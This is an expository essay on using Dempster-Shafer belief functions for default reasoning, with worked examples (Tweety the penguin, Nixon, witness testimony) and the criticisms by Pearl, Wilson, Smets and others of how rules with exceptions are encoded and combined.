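# Belief Functions as a Basis for Default Reasoning, and Where Their Numbers Come From

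## What is a default, and how does a belief function measure support?

Default reasoning is reasoning from rules that hold in general but have exceptions, such as "birds fly". People use it in everyday life, medicine and science, and it became a subject of formal logic in the late 1970s. The theory of belief functions, or Dempster-Shafer theory, came out of statistics about a decade earlier. It measures how strongly evidence supports a claim and allows part of a person's belief to remain uncommitted. By about 1990 researchers were using belief functions to represent rules with exceptions, but some critics found the results unacceptable.

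### Rules with exceptions

In the usual example, someone who knows that birds generally fly and hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw that conclusion, even though everything they knew before is still true.

Classical logic does not allow this because it has a property called monotony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines monotony to mean that if a claim follows from a set of premises, it also follows from every larger set that contains them. New information can therefore add conclusions but never remove them. Rewriting the rule as "all birds fly" produces a contradiction when combined with "penguins are birds", "penguins do not fly" and "Tweety is a penguin", and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. Logics that give up monotony are called non-monotonic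 logics.

A default is a rule that holds generally but has exceptions. It is written a → b and read "generally, if a then b". Benferhat, Saffiotti and Smets (1995), in *Belief functions and default reasoning*, point out that the arrow differs from material implication, the ordinary logical formula "not a, or b". If a is "is a bird" and b is "flies", the material implication is false for a flightless bird, but the default "generally, birds fly" still holds.

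A default also differs in kind from the facts it applies to. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, classes "birds fly" as knowledge because it concerns a general tendency. "Tweety is a bird" is evidence, a summary of what someone observed in one case. "Tweety flies" is a belief, which comes from applying the knowledge to the evidence. A theory of default reasoning has to specify which beliefs a given set of defaults and facts supports.

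### Requirements on default reasoning

Many papers test their proposals on a few small examples. The table lists five requirements, with examples that Benferhat and colleagues use.

| Requirement | Defaults | Facts about the individual | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Birds fly; penguins are birds; penguins do not fly | A bird and a penguin | It does not fly |
| Ignoring irrelevant facts | Birds fly | A red bird | It flies |
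| Inheritance of unaffected properties | Birds fly; birds have legs; penguins are birds; penguins do not fly | A penguin | It has legs |
| No conclusion in cases of ambiguity | Quakers are pacifists; Republicans are not pacifists | Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican | Nothing about pacifism |
| Indifference to repeated rules | The Quaker rule, entered twice; the Republican rule, entered once | Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican | Still nothing about pacifism |

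Under specificity, the least controversial of the five principles, a rule about a subclass overrides a conflicting rule about the wider class. Inheritance is harder to state exactly. Because penguins are exceptional birds, a very cautious reasoner might refuse to credit them with any typical property of birds, a fault called inheritance blocking or the "drowning problem". Some caution may still be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by the philosopher Robert Koons that causal relations determine which properties carry over. Strong forelimb muscles are related to flying, so penguins should not inherit them by default. Legs are a safer example of a property they inherit.

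A "credulous" reasoner adopts as many conclusions about Nixon as consistency allows and then looks at the alternatives, one in which he is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A "skeptical" reasoner adopts neither conclusion. Benferhat and colleagues take the skeptical approach. They also distinguish ambiguity from plain inconsistency, where two defaults with the same condition have opposite conclusions ("generally, if a then b" and "generally, if a then not b"). The requirement about repeated rules guards against vote counting. If a method prefers whichever conclusion breaks fewer rules, then writing the Quaker rule twice makes it conclude that Nixon is a pacifist, even though the repetition adds no information.

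Benferhat and colleagues also require, more generally, that conclusions obey System P, the inference rules that Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor published in 1990. These rules are widely taken as the minimum for default reasoning. One of them, cautious monotony, requires that if the premises support two conclusions, adding one conclusion to the premises must leave the other supported. According to the same paper, no known system met all of these demands in 1995.

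### Mass, belief and plausibility

A possible world assigns true or false to every basic statement under discussion. With the two statements "it is a bird" and "it flies", there are four worlds. Ω is the set of all worlds, exactly one of which is the actual world. Every claim corresponds to the set of worlds in which it holds, so "it is a bird" corresponds to two worlds, one in which it flies and one in which it doesn't.

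A mass function m gives each set of worlds a number between 0 and 1, subject to two conditions:

m(∅) = 0, and the sum of m(A) over all sets A ⊆ Ω is 1.

The mass m(A) is the share of belief that supports the claim that the actual world is in A but doesn't support any smaller set within A. Unlike probability, mass assigned to "it is a bird" doesn't have to be divided between flying birds and flightless ones. Sets with non-zero mass are called focal elements.

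Two further quantities follow from the masses. The belief in a claim is the total mass that implies it, and the plausibility is the total mass that is compatible with it:

bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all B ⊆ A

pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

Plausibility is also equal to 1 − bel(not A), since whatever mass fails to contradict A is compatible with it.

Suppose someone glimpses an animal at dusk and assigns a mass of 0.3 to the single world in which it is a bird and flies, 0.6 to "it is a bird", and the remaining 0.1 to Ω. Belief that it is a bird is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and the plausibility is 1. Belief that it flies is 0.3, but the plausibility is also 1 because none of the evidence is against flying. Belief that it does not fly is 0, and the plausibility is 0.7. The mass of 0.6 adds to the plausibility of both flying and not flying, but not to the belief in either. If all the mass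 were on single worlds, belief and plausibility would be equal and the function would be an ordinary probability.

People disagree about what a number such as 0.3 means. For Glenn Shafer, the statistician who gave the theory its present form, belief in a hypothesis measures the strength of the arguments for it. Pearl translates this into a "probability of provability", the probability that the available evidence is enough to compel the claim, and asks why anyone should want it. An engineer diagnosing a circuit normally needs the probability that a component is faulty. Using the probability that it must be faulty for lack of any other explanation could lead to a poor choice of which part to replace. This objection is strongest when someone must act on the number, and weaker for default reasoning, which is largely about what a body of information gives reason to conclude.

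### Combining two testimonies

The simplest belief functions have at most one focal element besides Ω. Such a function gives some mass s to one claim and all the rest to the set of all worlds:

m(A) = s, and m(Ω) = 1 − s.

This is a simple support function, the only kind Smets and Hsia (1990) use in their treatment of defaults, apart from stated exceptions. It is a natural way to represent testimony from a witness of limited reliability. In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) supposes that his friend Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9, reports that a limb fell on his car. If she is reliable, the limb fell, but her report may be true even if she is not, so the remaining 0.1 supports nothing in particular. This gives a mass of 0.9 to "the limb fell" and 0.1 to Ω. Belief that no limb fell is zero, which means only that Betty's report gives no reason to think so.

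Now a second friend, Sally, whose reliability is also 0.9, independently reports the same thing. Dempster's rule combines the two mass functions. It pairs every focal element of one with every focal element of the other, places the product of their masses on the intersection of the two sets, discards the pairs that contradict each other, and rescales what is left so that it adds up to 1. For any non-empty set A,

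(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = [sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − k),

where k is the sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅. For Betty and Sally there are four pairs:

| | Sally: "the limb fell", 0.9 | Sally: Ω, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Betty: "the limb fell", 0.9** | "the limb fell", 0.81 | "the limb fell", 0.09 |
| **Betty: Ω, 0.1** | "the limb fell", 0.09 | Ω, 0.01 |

No pair is contradictory, so k = 0 and no rescaling is needed. The combined mass on "the limb fell" is 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.99, and 0.01 stays on Ω. In general, two agreeing witnesses with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ produce a belief of 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The English bishop George Hooper had found this formula by 1699.

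The rescaling matters when the witnesses disagree. If Sally reports that no limb fell, she and Betty cannot both be reliable, so the 0.81 probability that both are is removed. This leaves 0.09 for Betty's version, 0.09 for Sally's and 0.01 for neither. Dividing each by their total, 0.19, gives 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19. This step assumes that the contradictory case cannot occur. Pearl accepts the assumption when the contradiction is physically impossible, as with a limb that both fell and did not fall. He rejects it for a task such as scheduling a construction project, because the constraints may turn out to be incompatible, and the possibility that the schedule cannot work should keep its probability.

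Dempster's rule also requires distinct evidence, meaning items whose uncertainties are independent. In Shafer's example, Betty and Sally both say they heard a burglar, but their reports are not independent because the same dog could have misled them both. Treating the dog's presence as a separate question solves this by dividing the evidence into three independent items, about the dog, Betty's reliability and Sally's reliability. Without a step like this, the rule overstates support. For example, counting Betty's report twice would raise belief from 0.9 to 0.99 with no new evidence. The same error could occur in any system where a default might appear twice.

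A special case of the rule covers learning something for certain. If the new evidence gives mass 1 to A, every old focal element shrinks to the part of it that lies inside A, and mass that has no such part disappears in the rescaling. This is Dempster's conditioning:

bel(B | A) = [bel(B or not A) − bel(not A)] / [1 − bel(not A)]

If the animal at dusk turns out not to fly, the mass of 0.3 on "flying bird" is discarded, the 0.6 on "bird" moves to "flightless bird", and the 0.1 on Ω moves to "flightless animal". Belief that the animal is a bird becomes (0.9 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86.

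### Ignorance

Mass on Ω is belief that the evidence has not yet assigned to anything more specific. When all the mass is on Ω, every claim that could be either true or false has belief 0 and plausibility 1, as does its negation. A single probability cannot represent this lack of evidence. Someone who gives "heads" a probability of 0.5 must also give "tails" 0.5, whether they have tested the coin a thousand times or have never seen it. A belief function distinguishes these cases by putting a mass of 0.5 on each side for the tested coin and a mass of 1 on Ω for the unknown coin.

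In *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians* (2007), Arthur Dempster, after whom the rule is named, gives each assertion a triple (p, q, r), where p is the probability for it, q the probability against it and r the probability of "don't know". Betty's report alone gives (0.9, 0, 0.1) for the fallen limb, and the contradictory reports give (9/19, 9/19, 1/19).

Belief functions cannot express every kind of partial knowledge. Pearl considers three events, exactly one of which will happen, and supposes we know only that each has a probability of at most 1/2. The matching belief function would need belief 0 and plausibility 1/2 for each event. A plausibility of 1/2 for the first event means a belief of 1/2 that one of the other two will happen, and since no single event has any mass, that pair must have mass 1/2. The same holds for each of the three pairs, so the masses would add up to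 3/2 instead of 1. Pearl concludes that the states of knowledge belief functions can represent are rather rare. His argument treats belief and plausibility as bounds on an unknown probability, a reading that Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, assigns to a different theory, imprecise probabilities. Pearl holds that the difficulty is relevant even to those who reject this reading, because people do have such knowledge and need a way to express it.

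### The origin of the theory

Dempster wanted to draw conclusions about a statistical population from a sample without first assuming a prior distribution, the probabilities that a Bayesian analysis needs before any data arrive. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) supplied the abstract framework. It starts from a space with ordinary probabilities and links each point to a set of possible answers to another question. In Betty's case, the starting space has two points, "reliable" with probability 0.9 and "unreliable" with probability 0.1. "Reliable" is linked to the set in which the limb fell, and "unreliable" is linked to Ω. The probabilities of the points become the masses of these sets, and the resulting lower and upper probabilities are what later writers call belief and plausibility. The paper also contained the rule of combination. Dempster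 recalled in *Statistical Inference from a Dempster-Shafer Perspective* (2010) that a further paper, from 1968, explained how Bayesian analyses form the special case in which a prior distribution over all the variables is available.

Shafer extended the calculus beyond statistics. His doctoral dissertation renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief", and his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, applied them to evidence of any sort, with simple support functions as the elementary pieces. The book dealt only with finite sets of possibilities, which made it easy to read and build on. In a *Foreword* to a later collection, Shafer credits Dempster with all the basic ideas and describes his own most influential contributions as simplifications. The name "Dempster-Shafer theory" dates from 1981, when J. A. Barnett introduced belief functions to researchers in artificial intelligence.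 The name covers several distinct models, and in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* Smets blames this for most of the confusion and errors in the literature.

In Dempster's construction, the masses come from probabilities on the starting space, such as the probability that a witness is reliable. "Birds fly" has no witness and no obvious starting space, but the early work on defaults needed a mass for every rule. Benferhat and colleagues remark that this work requires numeric values "whose origin is often an open question", and they try to avoid exact values by using masses infinitely close to 0 or 1. The first question is therefore whether belief functions can represent rules with exceptions, so that we can conclude that penguins don't fly but do have legs, and leave open whether Nixon is a pacifist. If they can, the second question is where the numbers come from.

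## How can a rule with exceptions be written as a mass?

Early users of belief functions treated a default much like Betty's report of the fallen limb. A rule of strength 0.9 puts a mass of 0.9 on one claim and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The claim has to be a set of worlds. For "if a then b", it is usually the set of worlds where the material implication, "not a, or b", is true.

### The usual encoding

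A rule of strength w becomes a simple support function:

m(not a, or b) = w, and m(Ω) = 1 − w.

The formula "not a, or b" excludes only one of the four possible worlds for a and b, the one in which a is true and b is false. By itself, the rule therefore gives no belief to a, b, or their negations.

Suppose we learn a. Dempster's conditioning moves the mass w to "a and b" and the remaining 1 − w to a, so b has belief w and plausibility 1. If "birds fly" has strength 0.9, learning that Tweety is a bird gives belief 0.9 that it flies and belief 0 that it doesn't.

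Pearl criticizes this encoding but grants that it gets this case right. It also works for a complete causal network, in which every variable has a probability for each combination of its causes. Replacing each probability with a weighted material implication and combining the implications by Dempster's rule reproduces the original probability model. Problems arise when some of the probabilities are missing, as they normally are for someone with only a few defaults.

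### Conditional embedding

Smets started with what a person would believe about b if they learned a, then looked for a belief function over all the worlds that gives those beliefs once a is known. Several functions may do this. *Evidential Reasoning with Conditional Belief Functions* (Xu and Smets, 1994) constructs two different mass functions on the same four worlds that lead to identical beliefs about b given a, given not-a, and given neither. Smets's method, conditional embedding, chooses the least committed function, the one that supports as little as possible beyond what the person stated. It takes each set that has mass given a, adds all the worlds in which a is false, and gives the enlarged set the same mass.

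In *On Conditional Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Jiroušek, Kratochvíl and Shenoy work through a case in which the person, supposing a, would give 0.8 to b and leave 0.2 uncommitted. Embedding puts 0.8 on "not a, or b" and 0.2 on Ω, as the usual encoding does. The two methods agree whenever the person gives some mass to b and leaves the rest uncommitted, but they differ when the rest counts against b. Someone who has counted birds and found that 90% fly would, supposing "bird", put 0.9 on "flies" and 0.1 on "does not fly". Embedding puts that 0.1 on "not a bird, or does not fly", whereas the usual encoding puts it on Ω, so under embedding the plausibility that a bird flies is 0.9 instead of 1.

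Xu and Smets find conditional beliefs more natural for people to provide and understand. When there are several rules, the method embeds each one and combines the results by Dempster's rule, which requires distinct evidence. Denœux and Shenoy point out in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) that this assumption is implicit. According to Jiroušek and colleagues, the statistician Russell Almond considers the assumption unrealistic unless the conditional beliefs are ordinary probabilities.

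### Why the mass is not a conditional probability

Since learning a gives belief w in b, it is tempting to read w as P(b | a), the probability of b given a. But the probability of the material implication is a different quantity:

P(not a, or b) = 1 − P(a) · (1 − P(b | a)).

The probability of "not a, or b" is high whenever a is rare. If 1% of animals were birds and only 10% of birds flew, "not a bird, or flies" would still have a probability of 0.991.

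No other formula does better, as the philosopher David Lewis showed in 1976. Suppose that some claim X had probability P(b | a) under every probability function P that leaves both "a and b" and "a and not b" possible. The equality would also have to hold after conditioning P on b, when the probability of b given a is 1, so P(X | b) = 1. By the same reasoning P(X | not b) = 0. Therefore

P(X) = 1 · P(b) + 0 · P(not b) = P(b).

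But P(X) was supposed to equal P(b | a), so being a bird could never change the probability of flying. *Deterministic Bayesian Logic* stresses that this result rules out such an X only within the original set of worlds, and it constructs a conditional in a larger set.

Belief functions do appear in another account of conditionals. For each world, a selection function selects a set of worlds in which a holds, and "if a then b" is true at that world if b holds in all of them. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) shows that the probability of this conditional is the belief in b under an updated belief function. The update moves mass to the selected worlds and is not ordinary conditioning, so this result is compatible with Lewis's.

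Pearl argues that belief functions have the same limitation because they assign probabilities to formulas. Suppose P(b | a) = 0.9 and P(b | not a) = 0.7, and we know nothing about the probability of a. Then b has probability at least 0.7 and not-b at least 0.1. The probability that a and b are both true or both false is at least 0.3, and the probability that they differ is at least 0.1. No single world has a guaranteed positive probability, because a might be certain or impossible. A belief function with these minimum values would therefore need masses of 0.7, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 on four different pairs of worlds, but these add up to 1.2 and masses must add up to 1.

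Pearl considers this a major shortcoming because he regards conditional information as the basic building block of human knowledge. A doctor, for example, may know how often a disease causes a symptom without knowing how common the disease is.

### Chaining, contraposition and reasoning by cases

One could drop the probabilistic reading and treat w simply as a degree of support. Pearl directs his examples at this position too, and he holds that they count equally against conditional embedding.

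Material implications form chains. From "if a then b" with strength w₁ and "if b then c" with strength w₂, Dempster's rule gives "if a then c" a belief of w₁w₂. The rules "if the sprinkler was on, the ground is wet" and "if the ground is wet, it rained" are each reasonable, but if both have strength 0.9, learning that the sprinkler was on produces a belief of 0.81 that it rained. It should produce none, since the sprinkler already explains the wet ground. A similar chain leads from penguins to birds to flying. Some programmers added special provisions to block unwanted chains, but Pearl objects that nobody knows in advance where they will be needed.

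The encoding also gives every rule's contrapositive the same belief as the rule itself, because "not a, or b" is equivalent to "if not b then not a". But in a world populated mainly by birds, some of them sick, we can accept that birds typically fly and deny that flightless things are typically not birds. Pearl's other example has two rules of strength m: intelligent people are popular, and fat people are unpopular. If we learn that Joe is fat, the second rule gives a belief of m that he is unpopular. The contrapositive of the first rule then gives a belief of m² that he is not intelligent, which is 0.81 when m = 0.9, although nothing in the example connects weight with intelligence.

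In reasoning by cases, a conclusion follows from each of several alternatives. Let "if a then b" have strength 0.9 and "if not a then b" have strength 0.7. The two mass functions combine as follows:

| | "a, or b", 0.7 | Ω, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **"not a, or b", 0.9** | b, 0.63 | "not a, or b", 0.27 |
| **Ω, 0.1** | "a, or b", 0.07 | Ω, 0.03 |

Belief in b is 0.63, but learning a would raise it to 0.9 and learning not-a would raise it to 0.7. This violates the sandwich principle, which requires the belief before learning whether a is true to lie between the beliefs that the two answers would produce.

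A hypothetical set of dietary rules makes the effect worse. The rule that Jews refrain from eating pork has strength 0.70, and the rule for Muslims has strength 0.90. If Joe is either a Jew or a Muslim, belief that he refrains is again 0.63. Pearl then replaces the rule about Jews with four more detailed ones, of strength 0.999 for Orthodox, 0.80 for Conservative, 0.40 for Reform and 0.20 for unaffiliated Jews. Belief falls to

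0.999 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.90 ≈ 0.0575,

which is well below the weakest rule. Each further subdivision adds another factor, so more detailed knowledge of Jewish customs produces less belief.

Xu and Smets explain that when we know only that one of several cases holds, Smets's disjunctive rule of combination also multiplies the beliefs that the separate cases would support. The product is therefore not the result of a poor choice of formula, and how one judges 0.63 depends on whether the sandwich principle should apply to belief.

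Pearl defends the principle as a guide to action. In one story, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin. Paul's belief that he will win is 0, because neither heads nor tails guarantees it, but it rises to 1/2 if he learns which sandwich Mary made, whether ham or turkey. Someone who acted on such beliefs might pay to find out about the sandwich, even though either answer would lead to the same belief about winning.

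Kerkvliet and Meester discuss an example with the same structure in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015), and defend the belief of 0. They argue that one quantity comes from a fair coin, but we do not know what process produces the other, so we have no grounds for believing that they match. Their argument is convincing if the unknown process might respond to the coin. But Mary made her sandwich before Peter tossed his coin, so Paul's chance is 1/2 whatever is in her sandwich.

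### Wilson's hidden condition

Wilson (1990), in *Rules, Belief Functions and Default Logic*, replies that the product is correct for one natural kind of rule. An uncertain rule may be a shortened form of a certain one with an additional condition n:

if n and a, then b, where P(n) = w.

The condition n may be unknown, or too complicated for the expert to state. For "birds fly", n might be that the bird is healthy, adult and of a flying species. When n holds, we know that the material implication is true, and when n fails, the rule gives no information. Belief in b is then the probability that we are in a situation where we know b, which Wilson distinguishes from the probability that b is true.

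Reasoning by cases involves two hidden conditions, n₁ for the rule about a and n₂ for the rule about not-a. If only one holds, b might be false, because the other rule might be the one that applies. So without knowing whether a is true, we know b only if both conditions hold. If the conditions are independent, the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Learning whether a is true adds knowledge, so on this reading belief in b ought to rise either way. Chains work similarly, because the conclusion follows only if the hidden condition of every link holds.

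This also suggests a way to estimate belief. A computer draws each hidden condition as true or false with its stated probability. If the conditions drawn contradict the facts, the computer discards that draw, which corresponds to the rescaling in Dempster's rule. Otherwise, it adds the rules whose conditions came out true to the known facts and checks whether the conclusion follows. Over many repetitions, the proportion of the remaining draws in which the conclusion follows approaches the belief.

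Wilson's explanation of what 0.63 measures agrees with Pearl's own reading of belief as a probability of provability. Pearl (1999), in a message headed *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, was answering Kathryn Laskey, who had never been able to justify a similar result to a subject expert. In her example, rules of 0.9 and 0.8 gave a belief of 0.72. Pearl found this number sensible as the probability of being forced to teach a certain class, even though the probability of teaching it lies between 0.8 and 0.9. There is still disagreement about when anyone needs the probability of being forced. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* (1992) describes a related disagreement over the burden of proof. Shafer wants to develop all representations of uncertainty in parallel and learn where each works best, while Pearl implicitly treats probability as sufficient until a rival proves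 clearly better.

The reply is weaker if we want to know how probable b is. Wilson calls belief a lower probability, a value that the true probability cannot fall below. In Pearl's example, 0.63 is a lower bound than necessary. The probability of b could be that low only if a were false whenever only n₁ held and true whenever only n₂ held. Joe would have to be a Muslim whenever he would refrain from pork as a Jew but not as a Muslim, and a Jew in the reverse case. We have no reason to expect this coincidence. The step that gives belief 0.9 after learning a also assumes that learning a leaves the probability of n₁ unchanged. If so, and if learning not-a leaves the probability of n₂ at 0.7, the probability of b is at least 0.7 whatever the probability of a.

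Wilson acknowledges another natural kind of rule, in which the expert knows P(n | a) instead of P(n). Someone who says that birds generally fly is probably describing birds, not a condition that is equally likely whether or not the animal is a bird. Their rule would then be of this second kind, and the sandwich principle would apply to it.

Independence between the hidden conditions is also doubtful in the examples of chaining and contraposition. "If the ground is wet, it rained" depends on the condition that nothing else wetted the ground, which fails if a sprinkler was running. "Intelligent people are popular" depends on the condition that no other trait makes the person unpopular. If Joe's weight has made him unpopular, that condition fails, and his unpopularity is no evidence about his intelligence. Wilson accepts that the calculation should include known correlations between rules, which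 would remove both absurd conclusions. But these correlations are additional information that the rules and their strengths do not contain.

### Rules that work in one direction

To avoid contraposition, Wilson replaces the material implication with an inference rule a/b, which permits the step from a to b but not from not-b to not-a. For example, "Typically, males don't have long beards" is a sensible rule, but it would be foolish to infer from someone's long beard that they are female.

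The hidden condition now determines whether the inference rule a/b is available. For each combination of hidden conditions, Wilson takes the smallest set of claims that contains the known facts, everything that follows from its members by classical logic, and b whenever it contains a and a/b is available. Belief in a claim is the total probability of the combinations whose set contains it.

The only fact about Joe is that he is fat. The rule about weight gives a belief of m that he is unpopular. The rule about intelligence is never used, because "Joe is intelligent" is not among the conclusions, so belief that he is not intelligent falls from m² to 0. But the sprinkler problem remains, because both of its rules are applied forwards, from condition to conclusion. Reasoning by cases gets worse. If we know only that Joe is a Jew or a Muslim, neither "Joe is a Jew" nor "Joe is a Muslim" is among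 the conclusions, so neither rule applies, and belief that he refrains from pork drops from 0.63 to 0.

The same choice exists in default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 and which Wilson also connects with belief functions whose strengths approach 1. A Reiter default can have a prerequisite: if we know a, and b is consistent with what we know, conclude b. Without a prerequisite it becomes: if "not a, or b" is consistent with what we know, conclude "not a, or b". Smets and Hsia compare how the two forms behave:

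| Known facts | Default with a prerequisite | Default without a prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | b |
| Not b | Nothing about a | Not a |
| a or c, with a default from each to b | Nothing about b | b |

Neither form suits every example. If kind people are popular and fat people are not, we don't want to conclude that John, who is fat, is unkind, so we need defaults with prerequisites. But if birds fly and bats fly, and Coco is a bird or a bat, we do want to conclude that Coco flies, so we need defaults without them.

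Neufeld and Horton (1989), in *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge*, question whether we should always want the conclusion in cases like Coco's. They imagine two classes that share the same three science students but each have two different arts students. Most students in each class study science, yet four of the seven people who take at least one class study arts. With more classes, the contrast can be made arbitrarily large. If 99 science students attend all 9,801 classes and each class also has one arts student of its own, every class is 99% science students, but only 1% of all the students study science. The example depends on the groups overlapping, because when groups have no members in common, the proportion in the whole must lie between the proportions in the parts. It therefore does not justify 0.63 in Pearl's case, where the alternatives were a and not-a.

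Smets and Hsia show how to express both forms of default with belief functions. For a default without a prerequisite, they add the variable "typical bird", give it a mass of 0.9, and state with certainty that typical birds fly. This variable has the same role as Wilson's hidden condition. If an animal does not fly, the belief that it is not a bird is 0.9.

To block that inference, Smets and Hsia add another variable, "I learn that it is a bird". Learning this makes it certain that the animal is a bird and supports "it is a typical bird" with mass 0.9. If we instead learn that an animal does not fly, the mass of 0.9 goes to "I have not learned that it is a bird", and we have no belief either way about whether it is a bird. Every one-way rule needs such a variable, and Smets and Hsia admit that this makes the network cumbersome. They leave the choice of form to the application, so whoever writes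 a default has to decide both how strong it is and whether it can also be used in reverse.

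## What does Dempster's rule conclude about a penguin that is also a bird?

Two rules conflict in the penguin example: birds fly, but penguins, which are birds, do not. Specificity requires the rule about penguins to override the rule about birds. Dempster's rule instead weighs the two masses against each other.

### Ginsberg's system

Semantic networks, a common way to store knowledge in the early 1980s, use labelled arrows to connect concepts such as "penguin", "bird" and "flies". The computer scientist Elaine Rich suggested that each arrow should carry a degree of confidence. Ginsberg (1984), in *Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule*, treated these confidences as ranges of acceptable probabilities and used statistical methods to combine them. *Implementing Probabilistic Reasoning* (1985) describes how Ginsberg then built a simplified form of Dempster's rule into MRS, a tool for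 building expert systems that about twenty research groups used.

Each fact in MRS carries a pair of numbers (a, b). The number a measures how far the evidence confirms the fact, b measures how far it disconfirms it, and 1 − a − b is unknown. If one rule gives a claim the pair (a, b) and another gives it (c, d), the mass on contradictory combinations is ad + bc, and Dempster's rule gives

support for the claim = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c) / (1 − ad − bc)

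support against it = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − d) / (1 − ad − bc).

In Ginsberg's example, one rule gives "flies" the pair (0.7, 0) for any bird, and another gives it (0, 1) for any ostrich. If Tweety is both, the formulas give (0, 1), so Tweety certainly doesn't fly. This is correct, but only because the ostrich rule has no exceptions. If the ostrich rule's pair were (0, 0.9), the result would be about (0.19, 0.73). The bird rule would then weaken the ostrich rule, which should override it because it is more specific.

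Ginsberg therefore proposed metarules, which are rules about when to use other rules. *A Model for Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule* (Deutsch-McLeish, 1990) reports that one of them forbids applying a rule to a class when a corresponding rule applies to a subclass. For an ostrich, the program would use only the ostrich rule and not the bird rule. This gives the desired answer, but it does so by leaving the bird rule out of what Dempster's rule combines. Pearl includes Ginsberg's metarules among the special fixes that he thinks an adequate theory would not need.

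The numbers also made the program harder to write. An ordinary program can stop as soon as it has proved that Tweety flies, but MRS had to look for further rules because the next one might be about ostriches. Users who needed speed could tell it to stop searching and accept any claim with support above, say, 0.9, at the risk of missing an exception. When new information changed the pair for a fact, MRS had to remove that fact's old contribution from every conclusion without changing what other rules had contributed. Ginsberg points out that this requires a combination rule that can be reversed.

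### The calculation for Tweety

Smets and Hsia describe how users of belief functions have sometimes handled the penguin example:

1. They give a mass of 0.9 to "not a bird, or flies".
2. They learn that Tweety is a bird, which gives a belief of 0.9 that Tweety flies.
3. They learn that Tweety is a penguin. They add "penguins are birds" with mass 1, and "not a penguin, or does not fly" with mass 0.95.
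4. They combine everything by Dempster's rule.

For an animal that is both a bird and a penguin, the bird rule puts 0.9 on "flies" and the penguin rule puts 0.95 on "does not fly":

| | Penguin rule: "does not fly", 0.95 | Penguin rule: Ω, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bird rule: "flies", 0.9** | contradiction, 0.855 | "flies", 0.045 |
| **Bird rule: Ω, 0.1** | "does not fly", 0.095 | Ω, 0.005 |

Dempster's rule discards the 0.855 mass on the contradiction and divides the other masses by their total, 0.145. The result is about 0.31 for flying, 0.66 against, and 0.03 uncommitted. Smets and Hsia expected 0.95 against flying and 0.05 uncommitted, because Tweety is a penguin and the penguin rule has strength 0.95. The plausibility that Tweety flies should therefore be 0.05, but Dempster's rule gives 0.34.

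The calculation has the same form as the one for Betty and Sally when they disagreed about the fallen limb, with the two rules as witnesses whose reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.95. The exact split depends on these masses, but any bird rule with a strength above 0 weakens a penguin rule that has exceptions.

### The rule that plays no part

Pearl explains that the statement "penguins are birds" has no effect on the result because it excludes only worlds in which Tweety is a penguin but not a bird. Knowing that Tweety is both already excludes those worlds, so the answer depends only on the other two rules. If birds were a kind of penguin, the bird rule would be more specific and should prevail, but the calculation would still give 0.31 and 0.66.

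Conditional probabilities do use the relation between the classes. Suppose that 0.05 is the probability that a penguin flies. Then

P(flies | penguin and bird) = P(flies and bird | penguin) / P(bird | penguin) ≤ 0.05 / P(bird | penguin).

If all penguins are birds, the denominator is 1 and the probability of flying is 0.05. If only 99% of penguins were birds, the probability would be at most 0.0505. The calculation does not use the proportion of birds that fly. In *On the Tweety Penguin Triangle Problem*, Dezert and Smarandache repeat the belief-function calculation with a mass below 1 on "penguins are birds" and get the same result.

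Pearl concludes that the difficulty would affect any method that encodes each rule as a separate belief function and combines them all in the same way. Dezert and Smarandache use a different rule of combination, which assigns the contradictory mass to disjunctions of the conflicting claims instead of discarding it. With the masses above, it gives a belief of 0.045 in flying and 0.095 in not flying. They take this to show that the question is undecidable, but specificity requires a definite answer.

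### Distinct evidence

Smets and Hsia agree that 0.31 is wrong, but they blame how people have used Dempster's rule. It applies only to distinct evidence, and the default rules about birds and penguins are not distinct. Every bird is either a penguin or some other kind of bird, so beliefs about whether birds fly are connected with beliefs about whether penguins fly.

Wilson's hidden condition for the bird rule, which might include being of a flying species, holds with probability 0.9. Dempster's rule assumes independence, so it multiplies this 0.9 by the masses of the penguin rule as if the condition were just as likely to hold for a penguin. Independence fails here because a penguin is not of a flying species, so learning that Tweety is a penguin shows that the condition does not hold.

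Smets and Hsia describe the connection with Smets's disjunctive rule. If "penguin" and "other bird" are distinct pieces of evidence, then

bel(flies | bird) = bel(flies | penguin) × bel(flies | other bird).

This equation shows why the beliefs are connected, but it cannot replace Dempster's rule in the example. The penguin rule gives no support to flying, so bel(flies | penguin) is 0 and so is the product, however strongly we believe that other birds fly. That would make a belief of 0.9 that birds fly impossible. Smets and Hsia say only that the beliefs about birds and penguins are related somehow even when the equation does not hold, and their own solution uses a different method.

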